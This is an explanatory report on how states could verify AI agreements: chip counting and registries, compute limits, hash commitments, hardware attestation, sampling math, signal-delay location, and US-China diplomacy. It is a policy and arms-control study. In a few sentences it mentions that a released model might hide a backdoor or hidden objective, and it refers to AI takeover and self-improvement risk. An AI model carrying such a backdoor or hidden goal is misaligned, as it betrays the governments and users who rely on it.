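# Verifying international commitments on AI chips, computing power and model release

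## What does it mean to verify a commitment about AI?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. For artificial intelligence (AI), the promises concern the specialized processors that AI depends on, the computations those processors run, and the resulting models. AI verification is much younger than nuclear arms control, which has had decades to refine its methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) dates intense policy attention to large-scale AI only from 2023.

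States have a reason to want verification, because restraint is risky for whoever goes first. When asked about a pause in dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on regardless. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes the remark to show how contested one-sided restraint is. A government with that worry might agree to a limit only if it can check whether the other side is complying.

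### Chips, data centers and models

An AI chip is a processor, descended from the graphics processing unit (GPU), that is built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The research organization Epoch AI compares chips by how many operations they can perform, using the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, as the unit. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 "H100-equivalents". AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, and the most advanced AI work takes many thousands of them.

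A cluster is a group of AI chips connected by links fast enough for them to share one task. A data center is a facility that houses one or more clusters. The largest data centers are hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. About 20 million AI chips were in data centers in July 2026, according to an Epoch AI figure that *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, quotes from The New York Times.

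A trained model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, chips process large amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at each step, for weeks or months. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that shapes an existing model's behavior. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work.

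Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential proposal for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) points out that anyone with the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

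Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so most proposals for verifying AI commitments start from computing power, or compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the advantages of compute: large computing sites are visible, suppliers can withhold chips, chips can be counted, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. But a chip count doesn't show how the chips are used, and the same chips can serve many purposes. OpenAI uses its chips both for research and training and to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two training runs differ at most in code and data.

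### From a promise to a judgement

Wasil and colleagues define verification as detecting non-compliance, ideally reliably and before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. A state can do some of this alone using satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms control specialists call national technical means. These can reveal the rough size of a data center but not what it computes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that verifying rules on computation requires the cooperation of the inspected party, whose chips or models the verifier checks.

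A commitment has to be precise before anyone can check it. Harack and colleagues set aside promises that concern only intentions or beliefs, since a verifier cannot observe them. Baker and colleagues look for rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. "Develop AI responsibly" names no such property, but "Train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP unless it passes these evaluations" could be checked. A precise rule can still miss its purpose, because a model can stay under a FLOP limit and do the harm that the negotiators wanted to prevent.

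Once there is a rule, the inspected party declares which clusters it owns and what it used them for. The verifier gathers evidence for and against that declaration from records, measuring devices, inspections, interviews and its own intelligence. It then reaches a judgement, which will rarely be certain; Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might consider sufficient. The last step is a response. If the finding is ambiguous, they suggest steps of rising severity, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. A refusal to cooperate is also evidence. Shavit compares it to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which would itself point to guilt.

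Some commitments seem to need no special verification. If a state promises to deliver a shipment of chips or publish a model, everyone can see whether it did. Harack and colleagues leave such acts out of their study, but note that the sender may have secretly modified the chips.

### Four questions behind every agreement

Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem into four questions. The table shows how they apply to a hypothetical agreement under which no training run may exceed a set number of FLOP unless the model passes safety tests.

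| Question | A violation that it would expose |
|---|---|
| Are declared uses what the owner says they are? | A company reports that a cluster is answering customers' requests. In fact the cluster is training a new model. |
| Do declared uses have the required properties? | The company reports a training run truthfully, but the run exceeds the limit and the model never took the tests. |
| Is all use of known data centers accounted for? | Every declared run is genuine, but together they fill only 70% of the chips' time. An unreported run fills the rest. |
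| Are there hidden data centers? | The unreported run takes place in a building that the verifier has never heard of. |

The division is meant to cover every possible large-scale violation. If all declared uses are genuine and permitted, and there are no undeclared uses, no such violation can exist. "Large-scale" here means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller uses, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

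A verification system is therefore about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three questions but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center. A government determined to cheat will build the hidden data center, so the overall chance of detection is near 20%. The rule is approximate because a violator could also do a little of the work in a known data center and a little in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part lower than the threshold for the whole, for instance at half.

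Few technical proposals attempt to answer all four questions. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, address whether declarations are accurate and whether all use of a known data center is accounted for. They leave aside whether the declared work obeys the rules and exclude hidden data centers from their scope, so an agreement could fail even if their device worked perfectly.

### Secrets, and the trouble with proving absence

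The evidence needed to verify a commitment about AI is also information that rivals would want to steal. A full record of how a company uses its chips includes model weights, algorithms, training data and customers' conversations. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, which has hindered verification before. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol partly because effective checks could have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

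The severity of the conflict depends on what the verifier needs to see. Baker and colleagues regard a list of data centers as much less sensitive than a record of their use, and observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that a military that considers its chips crucial to its power will not want a rival to know where all of them are. Visits to civilian sites seem to pose less of a conflict. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. That reassures the inspected party, but it also means inspectors can verify little about what the chips are doing from a visit alone.

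A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks the capability, or that no team in the country is working on it, the state would have to rule out every place where the work might be going on. According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers deal with this in three ways. They base their checks on declared sites and objects, which are limited in number, and search separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also rely on the finite supply of chips, since every chip with a known and permitted job is one fewer available for a secret project.

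Accounting for most of a country's chips limits undeclared work but can still leave enough for a large training run. Suppose a country holds one million H100s and the verifier can account for the work of 950,000. At most 50,000 remain for undeclared work. At the rate Shavit assumes for an H100, 10^15 operations per second, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in under two and a half days. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but at a third of that rate the run would still take only about a week. The limit of 50,000 also holds only if the total of one million is correct, and secret chip production would make that total too low. Model weights have no such total to start from, because one copy can easily be turned into a thousand.

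### Hash commitments and attestation

Cryptography can ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Imagine a woman who wants to prove later that she predicted an election result, without telling anyone now. She writes her predicted winner's name on paper, seals it in an envelope and gives it to a friend. The friend learns nothing before election day, and the woman cannot change her prediction.

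A hash commitment lets an inspected party commit to the contents of a file without revealing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a changed file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or construct a second file that matches. The inspected party hands over the string at once and keeps the file. If the verifier later challenges that record, the inspected party produces the file, and recalculating the string shows whether the file still matches. Harack and colleagues stress that a party can commit to a huge body of records this way and reveal only a tiny fraction, chosen by the verifier.

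Shavit proposed that AI chips hash occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Cankaya and colleagues would instead hash all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and a secure facility would test any challenged record without showing the verifier its contents. A hash can show that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but a false record can be hashed too, so the verifier also needs reason to believe that the record came from the right machine or cable.

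Attestation is meant to provide grounds for believing that a commitment is being kept. It is a signed statement by a device about its identity, location or software. For example, before a banking app opens, it can ask a security component in the phone to confirm that nobody has altered the operating system. The component signs its report with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key. An AI chip could report which software it is running in the same way. The Nvidia H100 already contains a protected area that shields code and data even from the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims that such areas might one day support, such as that a particular safety test produced a particular result or that total training compute stayed below a threshold, but finds that this use on AI chips still requires research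 and development.

The key is the weak point of attestation, because the chip's owner has physical access to it for years. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally agree that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could later find, so Shavit combines attestation with physical inspection of randomly chosen chips.

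### How many records must a verifier check?

Nobody can examine everything that a large data center does, so verifiers take random samples. If a share f of the records is false, a record drawn at random is honest with probability 1-f. The chance that all n records in a sample are honest is (1-f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1-(1-f)^n

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier finds a false one about 95% of the time. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, only 0.1% of records are false, and 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

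| Share of false records | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for a hundred thousand. This makes the method attractive for very large data centers. However, it is likely to miss rare violations. A sample of 300 would miss a single false record among a million in 9,997 cases out of 10,000.

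Repeated sampling makes a continuing violation more likely to be detected. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, assumes an inspected party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, and such a party loses if it is detected even once. The 26% chance of detection in the table rises to 97% within a year if the violation continues and the verifier draws 300 new records every month.

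The formula assumes that the inspected party committed to all its records beforehand and cannot predict which ones the verifier will choose. Otherwise, the party could make sure the sample contained no false records. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it checks. If it misses half of them, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. The formula does not distinguish cheating from accidental errors, but according to the working draft, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray may also cause a mismatch.

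The share f also depends on the kind of violation. Shavit applies related arithmetic to chips and estimates how many inspections it would take to catch a forbidden training run within 30 days with 90% probability. If an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 771, because it occupies far more chips and leaves traces on each of them. Sampling therefore works best for catching large violations, which are the ones most proposals target.

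Above all, the records must be complete. If the verifier does not know about a data center, the pool of records will not include it, and even the largest sample from that pool will miss it.

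## Which promises about chips, compute and model release need independent checking?

Governments can make two kinds of promise about AI. In a promise of restraint, a state agrees not to do something, such as export a chip, start a training run above a certain size or publish a model. In a promise of action, it agrees to do something, such as deliver chips, open a data center to inspectors or publish a model's weights. One secret act anywhere breaks a promise of restraint, so the other side has to worry about every place it cannot see. A promise of action seems easier to check, because the other side can watch for the act and complain if it does not happen.

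Either kind of promise can concern chips, compute or models. The table shows what a rival could learn about each with its own satellites, trade data, intelligence services and internet connection.

| Promise | What the other side can see unaided | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips, restraint:** not to export them to a certain country, or not to own more than a set number | Large data centers, published sales figures | Smuggled chips, small sites, who rents time on chips abroad |
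| **Chips, action:** to deliver or destroy a number of them | The shipment arriving, or chips going into a shredder | Whether the delivered chips are unaltered, or whether the destroyed ones were the whole stock |
| **Compute, restraint:** not to run training above a FLOP limit | A site's buildings, cooling and power supply | What the chips are computing |
| **Compute, action:** to admit inspectors, or to give another state remote use of a data center | Inspectors entering, or a service that responds | Other sites, or whether the operator copies the users' data |
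| **Models, restraint:** not to train a certain kind of model, or not to pass on its weights | A public release | Secret training, private copies, use inside the company |
| **Models, action:** to publish weights, or to hand over a model for testing | Files that anyone can download and run | Whether this is the agreed model, and whether it has hidden functions |

A state that promises not to do something can hide the whole activity, while a state that promises to do something puts the object in plain view and can hide only some of its properties. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states can already verify agreements to transfer knowledge or chips, provided the sender can accept the risk of misuse. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, though five years of serious effort could change that. They are least optimistic about rules on AI-enabled weapons,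 which would remain hard to verify even then.

Agreements often include both kinds of promise. When one state sells chips to another under license, the seller promises to deliver them, and the buyer promises not to resell them or use them for forbidden purposes.

### Rules in force or in draft

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Officials previously needed to know where a chip was, and now they also need to know who is using it. Satellite images and customs records don't show this, and the name on a rental contract may belong to an intermediary.

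China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore serve foreign customers from a server in China without a license, but might need one to put the same model on a server in Singapore, even though the customers might not notice any difference. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

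Both measures are rules that a state makes for its own exporters. The United States has promised China nothing about remote access, so it does not owe China evidence that the rule is working, but it does need evidence from American exporters and from data center owners in third countries. A rival needs to verify a commitment when it gives something up in return, for example if China accepted a limit on training because the United States had accepted the same one.

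Rules on models are looser. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so security agencies can test what the models could do in a cyberattack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies involved in US-China talks on AI, stresses that participation is voluntary. The European Union, the United States and China also have schemes in which developers report on their own systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that such reports do not replace outside verification.

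### What governments are discussing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the generalist diplomats who ran the talks had neither technical expertise in advanced models nor authority over them.

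Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the meeting, but the United States issued no parallel statement at the time. Asia Society reads this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies had prepared unevenly. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

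By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments were describing the dialogue in almost the same words. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and adds a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council's text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) use "AI" in both places. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers use the word much more narrowly, for a system that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. A rule about "superintelligence" would therefore need a definition before anyone could check compliance. The presidents discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19 but did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails"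 for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. However, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly observe whether a human took part in such a decision, or whether that person did more than press a button.

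The incident channel is a promise to act, and each side will know about the calls it receives but not about those the other side decided not to make. Harack and colleagues note that states have not consistently met a similar duty to report health emergencies to the World Health Organization.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Verifiers cannot yet measure compliance with its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to examine how to turn such broad goals into concrete claims that the other side could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification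 of Frontier AI*).

### What researchers and companies have proposed

Proposals from outside government contain far more numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is an American organization that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train the most powerful systems of 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

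A FLOP limit caps the number of computing operations, which can be counted, as a substitute for measuring how dangerous an AI system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that states would ideally restrict dangerous AI on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that.

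The MIRI draft also prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit supports the training limit because 16 of these chips, each running at a third of the 10^15 operations per second that Shavit assumes for an H100, would take about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 in about three weeks, so a small unmonitored site could still carry out some training runs that are supposed to need approval.

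Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute. This is the hardest of their proposed promises to verify, since the banned research may need little more than a few people with an idea. They rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on the fact that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

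*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* outlines its opening steps: each country declares its computing infrastructure, the world temporarily stops new training runs, and training resumes after long negotiations. The United States and China move their chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can inspect them, while other auditors watch the chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China had a million H100s, the other 1.5% would still be enough for a large training run.

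Plan A's authors put the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, as Rodriguez and Cox report.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause and asks for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. It would also set "speed limits", including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The purpose is to prevent a cycle in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement.

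To check a promise to wait, an outsider would have to know when the stronger model was ready, which is when the wait begins, and whether anyone had already used it to develop its successor. Both are internal matters that leave no public trace. When Anthropic delayed some of its own training, for instance, the public learned of it from an essay by Amodei, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders the information they lack. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily, but a Chinese government considering whether to match an American slowdown would still have to decide whether to believe the evaluators.

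### Objections to the limits

Some critics doubt that chips are the right thing to control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites widespread reports of smuggling, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. It also points to developers who get more out of each chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. If capability depends less and less on compute, a verifier could count every chip correctly and still miss a dangerous model.

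The scarcity of chips still seems to slow developers down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centers. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's best guess for the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. With a tenth of the compute, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8 times. On these figures, a chip limit slows progress but does not stop it, so a FLOP threshold would need regular revision. Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds with controls on who may use advanced models and through which cloud services.

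Tom Davidson, who researches rapid AI progress, raises a different problem with Plan A. The plan restrains research but lets the stock of chips grow, so if the agreement collapsed, states could quickly turn a huge amount of compute to the forbidden work. Davidson calls this problem "dry tinder". Larsen considers a version that limits the compute itself and thinks it would also be easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can follow research, which is a reason to consider verification when choosing what states should promise.

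Other objections concern politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that an American president could not simply carry out Plan A, because private companies own the data centers, courts protect property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's more modest proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking a procedure to settle disputes. If one side thinks the other is doing something unsafe, it can threaten to destroy the other's most valuable computing investments, but the plan offers little short of that. Better evidence would not help much if the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about what was safe.

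Some people also fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of ordinary computer users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that consumer hardware can stay outside the controls for now. That exemption depends on how much consumer hardware there is. Plan A suggests that if production of consumer chips were on course to roughly double, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

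The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures, and that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies. It prefers a conditional rule, under which governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to shift people and chips to safety research or to applications of existing models. This would hold back less progress in ordinary times, but verifiers would have more to do, because they would have to establish that the company had crossed the threshold and then what it was using the chips for instead.

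### Rules that may need no outside check

A government might restrain its own companies because it fears what they could build, whatever its rivals do. Larsen describes a "domestic-first" variant of Plan A in which the United States would regulate AI at home strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level. Other countries might do the same for their own reasons, which would make an international agreement unnecessary.

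Scher and colleagues think restraint by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But a country that mainly fears losing control of its own systems gains something from restraint even when others carry on. It needs to know what a rival is doing if it fears the rival's systems, or believes that one uncontrolled system anywhere would threaten everyone.

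Some promises of action are also easy for the recipient to check. If a state promises to share AI profits by paying another state $1 billion, the recipient can look at its bank account. Harack and colleagues add that if the payment depends on how well certain companies do, someone must verify the companies' accounts. Other promises matter too little to justify inspectors. If a state promises to report problems through an incident channel and doesn't, the other state is no worse off than it was without the channel, unless it cut back its own monitoring because it expected to be told.

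A practical test is whether the other side would have acted differently had it known the promise was false. For example, a state has reason to check if it would have bought chips elsewhere, kept its own model secret or continued a training run.

### Why a visible act still needs checking

By that test, many promises to deliver chips or publish models need checking, even though the act takes place in public. Suppose one state agrees to send another 10,000 AI chips, and the recipient closes a disputed data center in exchange. Customs officers can count the chips, and engineers can run standard programs to check whether they are as fast as the agreement requires. But the chips could pass both checks and still contain an undisclosed function that lets the sender disable them or read their data. The recipient would then have closed its data center and be relying on hardware that its rival can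 disable or spy on.

Harack and colleagues say that the recipient may want assurance that it is getting the correct share of chips and that nobody has tampered with them. They suggest supply chain controls, perhaps with a registry of chips. In their historical example, the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to help secure its nuclear arsenal, which would have served both countries. The Pakistani government worried that the same technology might let the United States prevent it from using its own weapons, and no method available at the time could settle whether it would. Watching the equipment arrive would not have helped, because Pakistan was worried about what the equipment could do.

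Some control functions will be public. For example, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. A buyer must know about a function to take it into account when deciding whether to accept the deal.

Publishing a model raises similar doubts. Anyone can download the weights and confirm that they produce a working model. Harack and colleagues distinguish between the authenticity and completeness of shared knowledge, and the same distinction applies to models. A release is authentic if the published model is the one the developer promised, such as the version that passed a set of safety tests. It is complete if the developer has not held back anything the agreement covers, such as a stronger version that it still uses itself. The files alone cannot establish completeness. Harack and colleagues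 describe the same problem with research, where sending findings is comparatively easy but it may be impossible to know whether other, secret research exists. Even a complete and authentic model might contain a backdoor or a hidden objective.

The same problem affects tests before release. A government that receives a model for 30 days can see that the developer has cooperated, but it still has to confirm that customers later get the model it tested.

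Witnesses can confirm that chips were destroyed, but not how many the owner has left, so the value of destroying them depends on a reliable count of the whole stock. Remote access has a further weakness because the provider must keep the promise over time. If one state lets another use its model over the internet, the provider still controls the data center and can alter the model, slow the service or withdraw it. A successful test at the start therefore does not show that the service will still work as promised later.

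Several things limit the danger. The recipient of a chip or a set of weights can examine it for as long as it likes, whereas a verifier looking for a secret training run may not know which building to visit. Thousands of independent researchers can study a published model. A supplier caught altering its products would also lose many customers besides the one it deceived. But a longer examination helps only if the methods can find what is hidden, and a supplier that expects to be caught only in a crisis may accept the risk to its reputation.

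How much checking is needed therefore depends on how the recipient will use what it receives. A university that receives a few hundred donated chips for weather research can probably accept them after ordinary tests. A defense ministry that plans to run its logistics on a rival's chips has much more to lose from a hidden function, as does a government that gives up its own project because the other side has published a model.

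The sender has a problem too, because once the chips are in the recipient's data centers, it can no longer see whether they go to another country or to a weapons program. Harack and colleagues consider transfers of AI resources to be limited mainly by the need for the recipient to show credibly that it will not use them against the sender's interests. Delivery, which the recipient wanted to check, is over in a day, but the recipient's restraint may have to last as long as the chips do.

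## Can every relevant chip be counted and found?

A limit on chips or computing applies for as long as the chips work, so the other side has to know where they are for years. Chips not yet made are easier to track, because nearly all of them will pass through a few companies where inspectors could count them. Millions of others have already left those companies, and a verifier has to trace them through sales records, buildings and power bills.

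*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by what each would achieve. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. Two include no measure for finding undeclared sites, the task that Koopmanschap and Barten consider most likely to fail.

### Following a chip from the factory

An AI chip starts on a silicon wafer, where a factory prints dozens of copies of the same circuit. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The manufacturer cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies, and joins the good ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This joining step, called advanced packaging, produces the working chip. Server makers then mount the chips on boards for data centers.

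| Stage | Who does it | What a verifier could count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Wafers, and dies on each wafer | How many dies work |
| Memory supply | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks delivered | Whether the buyer has used them yet |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, each with its own number | Where they go next |
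| Sale | Chip designers, server makers, resellers | Orders, invoices, export licenses | Whether the named buyer is the real user |
| Installation | Data center owners around the world | Chips in their racks | Whether they stay there |

Inspectors can check counts from different stages of production against one another. Suppose each chip of a certain design uses six stacks of memory, and memory makers deliver six million stacks for that design. If the packaging company reports 900,000 finished chips, those account for 5.4 million stacks. The remaining 600,000 would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Spoiled parts or unused stock might explain the gap, but the company would have to show them to inspectors.

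Counting chips through their suppliers works only because there are few suppliers. If there were hundreds of memory makers, a verifier would need access to all of them before it could trust the total. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work). They describe a system that would track each new chip from fabrication to installation, refuse most transfers to places outside the system, and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They expect this system to be technically sufficient today, mainly because governments could halt production at the few factories that matter if tracking failed.

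Halting production would have a high economic cost for a government. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they don't examine how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The difficulty is most obvious for chip factories in China. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might open their companies' records to a verifier that the United States trusted, but only the Chinese government can admit inspectors to a factory in China.

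Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could covertly build a plant for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because such plants are so large and complicated. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips if later agreements have to cover simpler chips, which smaller factories can make. Even a smaller factory would be bigger and easier to find than a data center that used its chips.

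Chip counts are currently least reliable after the chips are sold. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that it had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Production records can't reveal a diversion like that, because it happens after the chips leave the factory.

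### Registries, inspections and seals

A chip registry, much like a land registry, would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and every sale or move would need a new entry. If a company reported selling 5,000 chips and the buyer registered only 4,000, the verifier would know which two companies to ask about the other 1,000. But two companies can agree on the same false entry, so someone also has to check the registry against the chips installed in data centers.

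Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count chips and install security cameras to ensure that declared chips aren't moved, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The method needs no new chip features and works equally well on old chips, but the host country has to let foreign officials into some of its most valuable buildings. Inspectors can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of counting every one.

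A seal is a numbered tag that breaks when someone opens the rack or crate it is attached to. An inspector who has counted the contents once can later check the seal instead of every chip, which makes repeat visits quicker. Seals work best for stored or switched-off chips, because technicians in a busy data center regularly open racks to replace failed parts, and each broken seal would need an explanation. In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, the owner would switch off chips that a verifier cannot otherwise be sure about, and the verifier would continuously confirm that they stayed off.

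### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also report its location over the internet. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between the server and the chip:

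d ≤ c × t / 2

Here, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply five milliseconds after sending it a message. The chip can be at most 750 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometers away, because light would need 30 milliseconds for the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 500 kilometers. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away.

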